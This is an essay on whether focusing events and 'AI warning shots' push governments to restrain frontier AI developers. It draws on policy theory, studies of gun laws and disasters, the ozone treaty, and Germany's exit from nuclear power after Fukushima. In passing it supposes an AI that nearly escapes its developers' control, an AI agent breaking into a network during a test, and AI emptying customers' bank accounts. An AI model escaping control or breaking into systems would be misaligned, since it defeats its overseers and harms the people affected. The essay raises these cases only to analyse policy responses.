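# Focusing events and AI warning shots as triggers for state action against AI developers

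## What focusing events and AI warning shots are

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, bring their home states income and military tools. Governments rely on these companies and promote them, so they have reasons to leave them alone. A common view is that a bad enough accident would change the politics. Political scientists have studied that possibility since the 1980s, mostly in disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes, which they call focusing events. People who work on the dangers of advanced AI use the term "warning shot", and many of them place some hope in one occurring. The two terms overlap less than they seem to, and an argument that holds for one can fail for the other.

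### Focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda of the US government. After interviewing people who worked on health care and transport policy, he concluded that statistics often fail to draw attention to a problem until something gives it "a little push". According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Kingdon thought the push could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine.

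Thomas Birkland, who specializes in such events, thinks this definition is too broad. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) argues that symbols and personal experiences have no definite time or place, and that people in politics constantly produce symbols, so only a crisis or disaster is an event in the ordinary sense. His own definition comes from *After Disaster* (1997), a book on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and he developed the idea in a journal article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). The definition has five criteria, and the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled crude oil along the coast of Alaska, meets all of them.

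A focusing event is sudden. A tanker breaks open on a particular day, whereas the same amount of oil leaking from pipelines over twenty years gives nobody an occasion for alarm. Birkland borrows the economist Anthony Downs's phrase for this, the "alarmed discovery" of a problem.

A focusing event is also relatively rare. The Exxon Valdez spill looked like an outrage in Alaska, but Birkland remarks that in an already industrialised area it would have seemed like one more in a long series of environmental injuries.

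A focusing event does harm or shows that harm could follow. The tanker wreck in Alaska left wildlife covered in oil, and it also showed what any other loaded tanker might do. Including possible harm matters for AI because it means that a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can count.

The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place, such as the Alaskan coast, or on a "community of interest", a group of people with a shared stake who need not live near one another. The customers of a single bank would be a community of interest, so an AI system that emptied their accounts would meet this criterion, but a slight worsening of the information everybody reads would not.

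Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Television showed the spill to the rest of the United States as it unfolded, and Birkland doubts it would have had the same influence twenty years earlier, when such pictures were harder to distribute. This matters politically because people who would rather keep a conflict small lose their chance to do so when everyone hears at once.

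Some very large crises don't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues applied it to COVID-19, counting mentions of several epidemic diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic had a profound effect on both, but it didn't fit the definition because experts had expected something like it and it unfolded slowly, all over the world. They concede that the boundary is blurred, since a fast enough rise in case numbers can push an issue onto the agenda much as a disaster does, as happened with swine influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014.

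Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. In his studies he measured deaths, property damage and the number of people an event might reasonably affect, then looked for the event's influence over the following two years. The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular, because the claim that focusing events draw attention would be true by definition if only events that had drawn attention counted. An event that meets the five criteria is a potential focusing event, and it becomes a focusing event once it has held the attention of the public and policymakers.

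Birkland's earlier work implied that people argue less about what went wrong when an event has a clear time and place, which helps them learn about the real problem. He now thinks that large events become symbols, which each side interprets to suit its own policy. If he is right, people may not agree on what an AI accident shows.

### Warning shots in debates about AI

The term "AI warning shot" has no agreed definition, and writers apply it to quite different kinds of events. In its most useful sense, it means an incident or demonstration short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a much larger danger to come.

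Some writers use "warning shot" to mean an event that causes actual harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes the warning shot that others predict as a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" that would frighten the competitors into cooperating. After a warning shot of this kind, people have died or lost a great deal, and the argument is about what the loss portends.

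Others use "warning shot" to mean a near miss. *Will there be warning shots?* gives a hypothetical example. It was published by If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In the example, a careful international project's AI becomes smarter than its engineers thought, sooner than they expected, and very nearly escapes, but nobody is hurt. The force of the warning depends entirely on a claim about what would have happened next, which a developer could dispute.

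The term "warning shot" can also cover a demonstration of capability in which nothing has gone wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of how researchers could set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* is a 2026 post in support of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. It gives a military example in which AI systems might write control software so good that one drone defeats ten with the same hardware running the best earlier software.

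The drone example shows how a warning shot can fail to be a focusing event. Defence officials might watch the trial and draw alarming conclusions about where AI is heading, while the public hears nothing of it for years. The event would lack simultaneity, and perhaps harm as well. Staged demonstrations also fit the term poorly. Birkland notes that policy scholars mostly reserve "focusing event" for unexpected events, which the main players cannot plan in advance for their own advantage as they can a protest rally. A test that a safety organisation designs to alarm legislators is closer to the rally. It may still persuade people, but evidence about oil spills and earthquakes gives little reason to expect that it will.

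The reverse case, a focusing event that is not a warning shot about AI, is easier to find. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States, and demanded a ransom. The operator shut down the pipeline, drivers queued to panic-buy fuel, and the White House became involved. The attack was a focusing event for infrastructure security because it was sudden and harmful, affected a definable region, and became known to everyone at the same time. It was not a warning shot about AI because it happened before capable AI agents existed. A cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026 is less clear-cut, since nobody had confirmed that AI played a part when MIRI's supporters wrote their post. Such an attack can be a potential focusing event whether or not AI was involved, but it becomes a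 warning shot about AI only if people come to believe that AI contributed.

The same post has a checklist for warning shots that lead to effective action, and it is instructive to hold it against Birkland's definition. Both require suddenness. The post asks for a visceral event, one that makes an impression, which is near to his criterion of harm, and for an unexpected one, which is near to rarity. It has no counterpart to his requirement of a definable place or community. It adds several conditions of its own:

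- The event comes early enough for a response to prevent the larger danger.
- People perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was.
- The event turns people against further AI development, where it might instead have made them keener on it.
- A well-formed policy response already exists, with advocates in a position to press for it.

These additions follow from a difference in purpose. Birkland wanted to explain attention, and his definition doesn't depend on how people respond to that attention. The MIRI post starts from a desired policy and works back to the event that would produce it. A cyberattack could meet all of Birkland's criteria and still fail the post's test, because the government might respond by buying more AI for its own defence. To explain when states restrain developers, we need to know how they respond to an event as much as how much attention it gets, and Birkland's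 criteria don't cover the response.

The term "risk awareness moment" helps distinguish an event from its effect on opinion. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, a 2023 blog post, defines it as the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high among the relevant audiences that extreme measures become possible, "though not inevitable". An AI system's failure could cause such a moment, and so could a book. A warning shot is therefore one possible cause, and many warning shots may never lead to such a moment.

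### How an event becomes a decision

Kingdon's multiple streams framework explains what is needed besides alarm for a law to pass. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the framework to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon's framework has three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention, and the policy stream holds the proposed solutions. The politics stream consists of who governs, what interest groups want, and what elected officials take the national mood to be. Change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics meet.

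Focusing events belong to the problem stream, along with indicators (statistics that track a problem) and feedback on existing government programmes. Many demonstrations that AI researchers call warning shots look more like indicators. For example, a test score that rises with each new model is an indicator, even if people find it terrifying.

A policy window is a short period in which a previously blocked proposal can be adopted. It can open when a focusing event draws attention to a problem, and it lasts only while the public and the media are still occupied with the disaster and the recovery.

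Policy entrepreneurs are people or groups who work to attach a prepared proposal to the problem while the window is open. After an event, they typically argue that existing policy failed and that their own measure would have prevented or reduced the harm. Their opponents can try to slow the process until the alarm subsides and the costs of acting become clearer. A company facing new restrictions can therefore benefit from delay even if it doesn't win the argument soon after the event.

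The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill was a focusing event that broke a years-long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 substantially changed American policy on preventing and responding to spills. Birkland writes that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but that they do not create new policies by themselves and that many disasters pass without any change in policy.

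### A scale of state responses

Acting against an AI company can mean anything from questioning it to shutting down its computers. The scale below orders these responses roughly from those that leave the developer free to those that take away most of its control.

| Response | What the state does | Does it bind the developer's conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Investigates an incident or a company | No |
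| Voluntary commitment | Obtains a promise that it cannot legally enforce | No |
| Disclosure duty | Requires the developer to report incidents, test results or safety plans | Yes |
| Liability | Makes the developer pay for harm that its systems cause | Yes |
| Access restriction | Limits who may use or supply a model, or requires a licence first | Yes |
| Order to halt | Forbids the developer to train or run a system | Yes |

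Only the binding responses count as coercive action. Inquiries are a borderline case because investigators can often compel a company to hand over documents or testify. An inquiry alone does not count, however, because the company is still free to build and sell the same products. Fines and other penalties have no row of their own because they enforce the duties in the other rows. The order of the rows is approximate because a ruinous damages award can hurt a developer more than a brief restriction on sales.

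*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the clearest reason to treat binding measures as a separate category. The paper models a race in which each developer compares the payoff from leading, L, with the payoff from following, F, and is indifferent when L = F. A disaster would hurt leader and follower equally, so the loss from it, D, cancels out of the equation. A warning shot may therefore convince every developer that D is larger than it had thought and still leave the pressure to deploy first almost unchanged. According to the paper, the warning works only if it is severe enough to prompt a change in the payoffs themselves, for instance through liability imposed from outside. This result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster harms everyone equally. A developer that expected to lose its own customers after an accident, while its rivals kept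 theirs, would have more reason for caution than the model implies.

An order to halt raises practical as well as legal problems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* envisages that evidence of an acute risk of catastrophic harm might trigger a halt, and asks whether the authorities would have several independent ways to shut off a data centre if they needed to. Without at least one that works, they could not enforce the order, even if it were legally binding.

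## How events move issues onto the government agenda, and how often policy follows

Many disasters get news coverage but don't change policy. An event leads to binding law only if organised groups take it up, persuade others of their account of what went wrong, and bring a workable proposal to a willing government before people lose interest. Alarm over an event sometimes strengthens those who want fewer restrictions.

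### From the event to the decision

After most disasters, journalists and politicians pay more attention to the problem, and they are mostly critical. DeLeo and colleagues distinguish this attention from agenda change, which happens only when a government starts to explore what it could do about the failure that the disaster exposed. For example, a minister who expresses shock at an AI accident is paying attention to it, but the issue is on the agenda once a committee takes evidence on licensing AI models. Researchers have tended to study either attention or agenda change. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) reviewed both bodies of work and found that agenda-setting research in the media tradition often has little connection with policy. Heavy coverage of an AI incident is therefore weak evidence that a government will act on it.

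Birkland found that focusing events also shift the balance between organised groups in favour of those seeking change. An MIT OpenCourseWare summary of his 1998 article gives his reasons. The more people hear about an issue, the more harshly they judge current policy. Groups in power normally have time to present events in a favourable light, but a sudden event takes that time away. Meanwhile, advocacy groups recruit members, protest and campaign. An AI company might keep more of its advantage than an oil tanker operator could, because the best records of what an AI agent did may be on the developer's own servers, whereas anyone can film oil on a beach.

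The groups then fight over what kind of problem the event revealed. If an AI agent broke into a company's network during a test, people could blame the company's weak security, the staff who set up the test, or the developer that trained a model capable of the break-in. A different party would bear the cost of the remedy in each case. People may also claim that nobody could have foreseen the event. DeLeo and colleagues list suddenness among the features that make an event influential, but they also note that the officials responsible can use it to shift the blame from human error to chance.

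On bitterly contested issues, this fight can use up all the attention. School shootings in the United States regularly reach the agenda but seldom produce new policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to policy entrepreneurs, who promote their own version of the problem and its solution so heavily that others get no attention.

A proposal that is ready has a large advantage at this stage. Brookings describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement, and analysts need time to prepare one. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a practitioner's 2025 post about influencing policy in Washington, reports that officials are easy to meet and often agree with radical ideas in private, but do nothing because they are waiting for a crisis to make the subject timely. The title refers to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that the actions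 people take in a crisis "depend on the ideas that are lying around".

The post's examples show how quickly this can happen. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers, the month after the September 11 attacks and long before any investigation had finished. It approved a rescue programme for the financial system three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. But legislators who act before anyone has established the causes may adopt whatever policies are already available, and according to the post, these need not be closely related to the crisis that produced them.

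The invasion of Iraq is an extreme case. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, cite research on how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after September 11 to argue that Saddam Hussein had ties to al-Qaeda. An AI accident could likewise help advance measures that have little to do with it. A reader of the Friedman post warned that policymakers in a crisis should expect many binders of proposals, prepared in advance by groups that differ widely in honesty. Another objected that the Trump administration had made many radical changes without any crisis. That seems right, and it fits Kingdon's framework, in which a change in who governs can also open a policy window.

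Even when a law passes, the government may have learned little from the event. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters send more money to existing institutions without any review of whether existing policy works. They distinguish instrumental learning, about whether a policy tool does its job, from social learning, about the underlying causes of the problem. A legislature could respond to an AI accident by doubling the budget of a testing institute that has no power over developers, which would count as a new policy but not as coercive action.

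Finally, attention fades, which Anthony Downs described in 1972 as part of an "issue-attention cycle". For some time, only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can solve the problem. People then learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Their interest declines, a newer issue takes over, and the old one gets only occasional attention after that. According to DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland differs from Downs in arguing that the burst of concern can create lasting institutions, as it did in aviation security around the world after the September 11 attacks.

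Single events tend not to open policy windows. DeLeo and colleagues cite a 2017 study by O'Donovan, which found that windows open as a government accumulates experience of a problem over several events, sometimes including events in neighbouring jurisdictions. Missing the short chance that follows one event may therefore matter less to advocates than the cycle suggests. The first serious AI accident might matter mainly because it makes officials take the second one seriously.

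### Why similar disasters get different responses

Birkland's evidence comes largely from US congressional hearings. He collected testimony on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and coded each speaker's affiliation and tone, according to a second student summary on MIT OpenCourseWare. In his "political model", the attention an event receives depends on five things: media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many participants join the discussion, and whether they support or attack current policy.

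The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare attribute this to there being more "politics" in earthquakes, which is visible in the hearing testimony. When a hearing concerned a particular earthquake or hurricane, witnesses mostly discussed disaster relief. When it concerned no particular event, hurricane witnesses still discussed relief, but earthquake witnesses discussed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal programme to reduce damage from future earthquakes. People in the earthquake field kept arguing about prevention between disasters, so an earthquake advanced a debate that was already under way, whereas a hurricane mostly led to requests for help with rebuilding.

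By this measure AI looks more like earthquakes, because it has research institutes and campaign groups that propose preventive measures even when nothing has just gone wrong. But unlike earthquakes, AI has companies that profit from it and have a reason to tell Congress that it is safer than people think. In this respect it is closer to oil spills and nuclear accidents, after which the groups in power have to play down the event or defend current policy. DeLeo and colleagues add that it matters which agencies and statutes already cover a field, and whether the problem falls within one policy area or several. An AI accident could concern a cybersecurity agency, a consumer regulator and a defence ministry at once, and each might treat it as a small part of its work.

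The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a broader theory, punctuated equilibrium, to explain why governments ignore most events and react strongly to a few. Its main statement is their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Governments can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave most policy to small communities of agencies, legislators and interest groups. Policy changes slowly as long as the members of such a community agree on a favourable image of their subject, such as cheap energy or national progress. Critics break this arrangement by giving the subject a negative image and taking it to a venue the community does not control, such as a different committee or a court. New participants then attract more attention, which attracts more participants, and policy can change abruptly after decades of stability.

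In this theory, a disaster is one of several events that can start the process, as is a court ruling. Under the theory, it is risky to extrapolate from the first few AI incidents, because a long run of incidents without any response is expected both shortly before a large change and in the middle of a long calm. This also makes the theory a poor forecasting tool. Neither Baumgartner nor Jones offers a way to tell beforehand which incident will set off the change.

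### How often policy follows an event

People who argue that warning shots will bring about regulation tend to cite Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez*, the ozone hole, and September 11. We remember these events partly because governments acted afterwards. If forty similar accidents led to one new law, and historians wrote only about that one, a reader would conclude that accidents lead to laws. Correcting this selection bias requires information about the accidents that did not lead to laws, which more detail about the famous cases cannot provide.

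In a related bias, people look back after a law has passed for a dramatic event that explains it, even when the law might have passed anyway a few years later. The *Exxon Valdez* spill, for instance, probably affected when the Oil Pollution Act passed more than whether it passed, because Congress had already debated such bills for years. To estimate how often policy follows an event, researchers need to list events first, by criteria unrelated to the outcome, and then look for policy change, as two large studies do.

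Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, studied floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards in 85 countries. They noted that earlier research had mostly examined one or a few cases and reached mixed conclusions. To measure policy, they used governments' ratings of their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 disaster-reduction activities under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 UN agreement. They compared the change in each country's average rating between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of hazard events in 2007–2011 and with the deaths, economic losses and people affected. They measured events and impacts relative to each country's own long-term average, since the theory is that unusual shocks cause reform.

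About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not report more of it. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative, and it remained so across four long-term baselines and after controls for income, type of hazard and starting score. Japan and Chile, both rich countries, suffered economic losses several times their thirty-year averages. Japan's included damage from the 2011 tsunami, which wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant. Yet Chile's rating rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain in the sample, while Japan's did not change. In Uppsala University's press release about the study, *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt said that researchers need to understand the political aftermath of severe events.

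This result is strong evidence that severity alone does not produce reform, but the study could have missed some real effects. Officials graded their own governments, and one major statute might barely change an average over 22 activities. Because the study measures change from each government's 2007–2011 rating, a response within months of a 2008 disaster would have raised that baseline, and the study would show little later change. The study also relates each country's policy only to disasters on its own territory, so it could not have detected a case like Germany's decision to close its reactors after an accident in Japan.

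Technology accidents, unlike natural hazards, have someone to blame. This should help campaigners, who can demand action against a named company. But the company can use lawyers and lobbyists to resist, and disaster-reduction policy rarely faces such an opponent. Nohrstedt and colleagues' data cannot show which effect is larger.

American gun policy is closer to AI policy in this respect, because well-organised opponents fight over it. For *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 enacted laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. They defined a mass shooting as a single incident, unrelated to gangs or other crime, in which someone unlawfully shot dead at least four people, including at least three who were not the killer's relatives or partners. They then compared states that had a mass shooting in the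 previous year with states that did not, before and after the shooting.

In their model, the expected number of bills in a state and year is

exp(state effect + year effect + state trend + β × shooting last year + other controls).

The state effect accounts for permanent differences, such as Texas having looser gun laws than Massachusetts, and the year effect accounts for anything that affects the whole country at once. β captures the remaining change after a shooting, and exp(β) − 1 expresses it as a proportion. This estimate can be read as causal only if shootings occur across states more or less at random. To check this, Luca and colleagues tested 32 variables and found that only unemployment predicted shootings. They also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random and, as expected, found no effect.

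A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills by 15 percent in the following year, or about 2.4 bills in an average state. This is a large response, since mass shootings caused only about 0.13 percent of gun deaths. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting leads to as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Media coverage is a plausible reason. An hour of gun-related stories on the national evening news in the ten days after a shooting was associated with 13 percent more bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the effect of coverage is hard to separate from the effect of the death toll.

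The effects on bills and laws differed greatly by the party that controlled the legislature:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more (not statistically significant) |
| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more (not statistically significant) |
| Laws loosening restrictions | 115% more | Fewer (not statistically significant) |
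| Laws tightening restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

In Republican states, mass shootings led to laws that made guns easier to own or carry. Florida, for example, allowed teachers to carry guns in schools after the Parkland high school shooting. Luca and colleagues suggest that politicians respond to attention by acting on the side of the issue where their voters trust them, and that supporters of gun rights were better organised in those years. Some evidence suggests that shootings with ten or more deaths led to stricter laws under both parties, but it comes from only eleven state-years.

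The figures on whether laws loosened or tightened restrictions are less reliable than those on bills. Luca and colleagues hired people to classify each law from a summary, and the two coders for a law disagreed 48 percent of the time. The estimates use only the 37 percent of laws that both coders described as clearly loosening or tightening. The effect on Republican legislatures is large enough to hold up despite considerable error, but the study could have missed a modest tightening effect elsewhere.

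An AI incident can likewise have a large political effect without leading to restraint. For example, a government might respond to an AI-driven cyberattack by buying more AI for defence, much like arming teachers after a shooting. The number of bills introduced after an AI incident would also be a poor guide to what will become law. But the comparison with guns is limited in two ways. Positions on guns had become entrenched over decades, while positions on AI are newer and follow party lines less closely. The year effect in the model also removes any response shared by the whole country, which is the kind a major AI accident would be most likely to cause.

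Better organisation might change the pattern even for guns. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects supporters of gun control to be better informed and better prepared with specific policies after future shootings than their predecessors were. If he is right, the figures from 1990 to 2014 reflect the balance of political forces in those years and may not predict what follows later shootings.

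### The ozone hole and the proposals that were ready

The treaty that saved the ozone layer is the best-known case of governments heeding a warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies lobbied against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on CFCs. Countries have since phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances from 1990 levels.

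The ozone treaty came within two years of the alarm, but more than a decade of preparation had preceded that alarm. The UN Environment Programme had already built a framework in which governments could negotiate. DuPont, a leading manufacturer of CFCs and one of the strongest opponents of regulation, began to support it after coming to see a profit in alternatives. The treaty followed a "start and strengthen" design, in which governments accept moderate limits first and tighten them as the evidence improves. Trade sanctions gave countries a reason to join. The Reagan administration also backed a strong agreement, despite its general dislike of regulation.

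In Kingdon's terms, the policy and politics streams were nearly ready, and the discovery of the ozone hole added the pressure that was missing from the problem stream. It was an unusual focusing event because the ozone had thinned gradually and only the discovery was sudden. AI researchers might make a comparable discovery, for instance that a dangerous tendency had been present in widely used models for years.

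DuPont's change of position would be the hardest part to repeat with AI. DuPont could replace one chemical with another, but a frontier developer ordered to stop training more capable models has no obvious substitute that would earn as much. It may find security standards or mandatory testing easier to accept, particularly if it already meets the requirements and its competitors do not. The case is also subject to the selection bias described above. It shows how preparation can help, but to judge how much, we would need to know about well-prepared proposals that failed.

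Petridou and colleagues examine whether policy entrepreneurs acted in advance or in reaction to events in three fast-burning crises and three creeping ones. In their account, entrepreneurs bear the personal or political risk of promoting a solution and assemble a team to carry it through, and they should have the solution ready before they draw attention to the problem. The study uses the six cases to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

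AI combines both kinds of crisis. The growth of capabilities is a creeping crisis, in which advocates have time to draft laws but struggle to persuade anyone that the matter is urgent. A serious accident would be a fast-burning crisis, with broad agreement on the urgency but little time for drafting. Advocates who write proposals during the creeping crisis can put them forward during the fast-burning one, which is roughly what happened with CFCs.

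### Which events and proposals reached the AI agenda

The US government began writing AI strategies well before most people had used a chatbot. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020, around 2,300 pages in total, and recorded the events, problems and solutions they mentioned. It defined focusing events more loosely than Birkland did, so a technical breakthrough or a rival's military programme could count.

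AI had already caused plenty of scandals by then, including wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes, but hardly any of them appear in the documents. Only 10 of the 63 documents mention a protest, scandal or disaster, while 40 mention another type of event, such as a technical advance, a computer's performance at a game, or a geopolitical development. Nearly 96 percent of all the events mentioned belong to this second group, and they were mostly reasons to develop AI faster.

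The proposals followed the same pattern. The most common "problem" in the documents was the risk of failing to realise AI's benefits. Four types made up 53 percent of the solutions Schiff found: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and wider adoption; better access to data; and a more skilled workforce. Officials discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents, but often in introductions and mission statements, and they attached fewer concrete measures to it. Schiff suggests that some ethical proposals went beyond what American policymakers found acceptable and that others looked technically unworkable. He also points to agencies that narrowed broad ethical aims to fit their usual work.

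If a major AI accident had happened in 2020, then, the ideas already available in the federal government would mostly have been ideas for promoting AI. Schiff's sample consists largely of executive branch documents, however, so it may miss other plans that members of Congress or campaigners had ready. He also coded the documents alone, and the sample ends two years before the event that did most to put AI on political agendas.

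OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a policy window for AI, although it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense because it did no sudden harm. The chatbot gained 100 million users in about two months, which made AI's abilities obvious to politicians and voters at the same time. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about the risks of AI. Several governments founded AI safety institutes, and Britain hosted other countries at a summit at Bletchley Park, where they issued a non-binding declaration. Most of these results fall at the voluntary end of the scale of state responses.

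The European Union's AI Act was an important exception. It is binding, and legislators amended it in response to ChatGPT to cover general-purpose models. They could do so fairly quickly because the Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, was already before the legislature when ChatGPT appeared.

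## Why Germany left nuclear power after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. By August Germany had a law that closed eight of its reactors for good and set closing dates for the other nine. No German reactor had failed, and tsunamis are hardly a danger there. The conservative and free-market liberal parties behind the law had extended the reactors' lives only months earlier. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that an AI accident will push a reluctant government to restrain its own companies. But Germany had already decided once before to give up nuclear power, and several other countries kept their reactors after the same accident.

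### Two reversals within a year

In 2001 the German government and the energy suppliers agreed to end nuclear power, and parliament made the agreement law in 2002. The law gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, rather than a closing date, according to *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its judgment on the exit. Companies could transfer allowances to newer plants, and a plant had to close once its allowance ran out.

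Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Free Democrats (FDP), which took office after the 2009 election, wanted to use nuclear power as a "bridging technology" until other sources could replace it. In autumn 2010 the coalition raised the allowances enough to keep the reactors running for an average of twelve more years. The law is dated 8 December 2010, three months before the tsunami.

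| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | Fukushima Daiichi loses its cooling, and three reactor cores melt down |
| 12 March | Some 60,000 people protest against one of Germany's oldest nuclear plants |
| 14 March | The government announces a three-month moratorium on the extension and a safety review of all 17 reactors |
| 15 March | The seven oldest reactors shut down temporarily |
| 27 March | The Christian Democrats lose power in the state of Baden-Württemberg |
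| 15 April | Merkel announces that her government will prepare phase-out bills |
| 30 May | The government announces the terms of the exit |
| 30 June | The Bundestag, the lower house, passes the law with 513 of 600 votes |
| 8 July | The Bundesrat, the upper house, passes it |
| 6 August | The law takes effect |

The policy lag, from the accident to a binding law, was 148 days. (Sources differ on whether the moratorium closed seven reactors or eight because the eighth, Krümmel, was already off the grid with technical problems.)

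The Fukushima accident brought Germany's planned nuclear exit forward by about thirteen years, from 2035 under the policy of early 2011 to 2022 under the new law. The new end date was only a year later than the 2021 date under the 2002 policy, but the law replaced that policy's flexible allowance with fixed deadlines. The 2035 and 2021 dates come from interviewers' descriptions of the two policies in polls that Meyer and Schoen (2015) used to study the reversal in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*.

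### Whether the risk looked different

Merkel explained the decision by saying that Fukushima had changed her mind about the risks of nuclear energy, and there is a reasonable argument for that change. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014) note in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* that the plant's sea walls were 5.7 metres high and met the regulatory requirements, but the waves reached 15 metres. If regulators in a rich and technically advanced country could misjudge the worst case so badly, German regulators might have overlooked something too, even if it wasn't a tsunami.

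The order of events suggests that Germany's decision didn't rest on a new safety assessment. The government announced the moratorium three days after the earthquake, before its experts had reviewed anything. In May, the Reactor Safety Commission concluded that German plants were at least as safe as Fukushima Daiichi and that the same sequence of failures was virtually impossible in Germany. It suggested improvements, mostly to older plants. This account of the report comes from Goebel and colleagues, who elsewhere call its outlook "rather negative", so the report may have been less reassuring than their summary. The advice to leave nuclear power within a decade came from an ethics commission, which the government had appointed to consider nuclear energy in its wider social context.

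The Federal Constitutional Court later wrote that no new finding about dangers could be derived from Fukushima. The main change was in how much risk Germans were prepared to accept, which is a legitimate reason for a democracy to change its policy. In Goebel and colleagues' data, the share of people who called themselves very risk-averse rose by 1.7 percentage points after the accident, about 15 percent of its earlier level, and did not fall when the government announced the exit.

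### Public alarm and the fear of losing votes

Goebel and colleagues could measure the accident's effect on public opinion unusually well because of a coincidence of timing. The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews about 20,000 people every year, mostly in the first half. In 2011 roughly half of the people in their main sample had given their interviews before 11 March and half afterwards. The date of an interview had little to do with anyone's views on nuclear power, so the two groups are comparable. Goebel and colleagues also had most people's answers from 2010, which let them compare each person with himself or herself. In simplified form, their model is

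very concerned about the environment = β₁ × (2011 interview on or after 11 March) + β₂ × (2011 interview on or after 30 May) + person effect + year and month effects + trend.

The person effect removes stable differences between people, such as some always worrying more than others. β₁ then measures the jump after the accident, and β₂ measures the further change after the government announced the exit.

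The share of people who were very concerned about environmental protection rose by 6 to 7 percentage points after the accident, from about 28 percent, then fell by 8 to 9 points after 30 May. Worries about crime, health, job security and the economy did not follow this pattern, and neither did environmental worries around the same dates in 2010 or 2012. The rise is therefore unlikely to reflect the season or a general increase in worry.

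Germans seem to have worried more about reactors near home than about Japan. In a poll on 14 March, 70 percent thought that a similar catastrophe could happen in Germany. Concern rose most among people living 50 to 80 kilometres from a nuclear plant. The relief after 30 May was about twice as large for this group, and for people whose nearest plant was one of the eight oldest.

It is less clear how much of that relief came from the government's announcement. Concern had begun to fall about six weeks after the accident, before the announcement, and would presumably have kept falling as news coverage faded. Goebel and colleagues reply that newspaper coverage faded just as quickly after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, when Germany announced no exit, yet concern stayed high for years. The comparison is imperfect because radioactive fallout from Chernobyl reached Germany, while fallout from Fukushima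 did no damage there. Still, the result suggests that a government can calm people by acting visibly. After an AI accident, a measure that looked decisive but did little about the danger would presumably calm people too.

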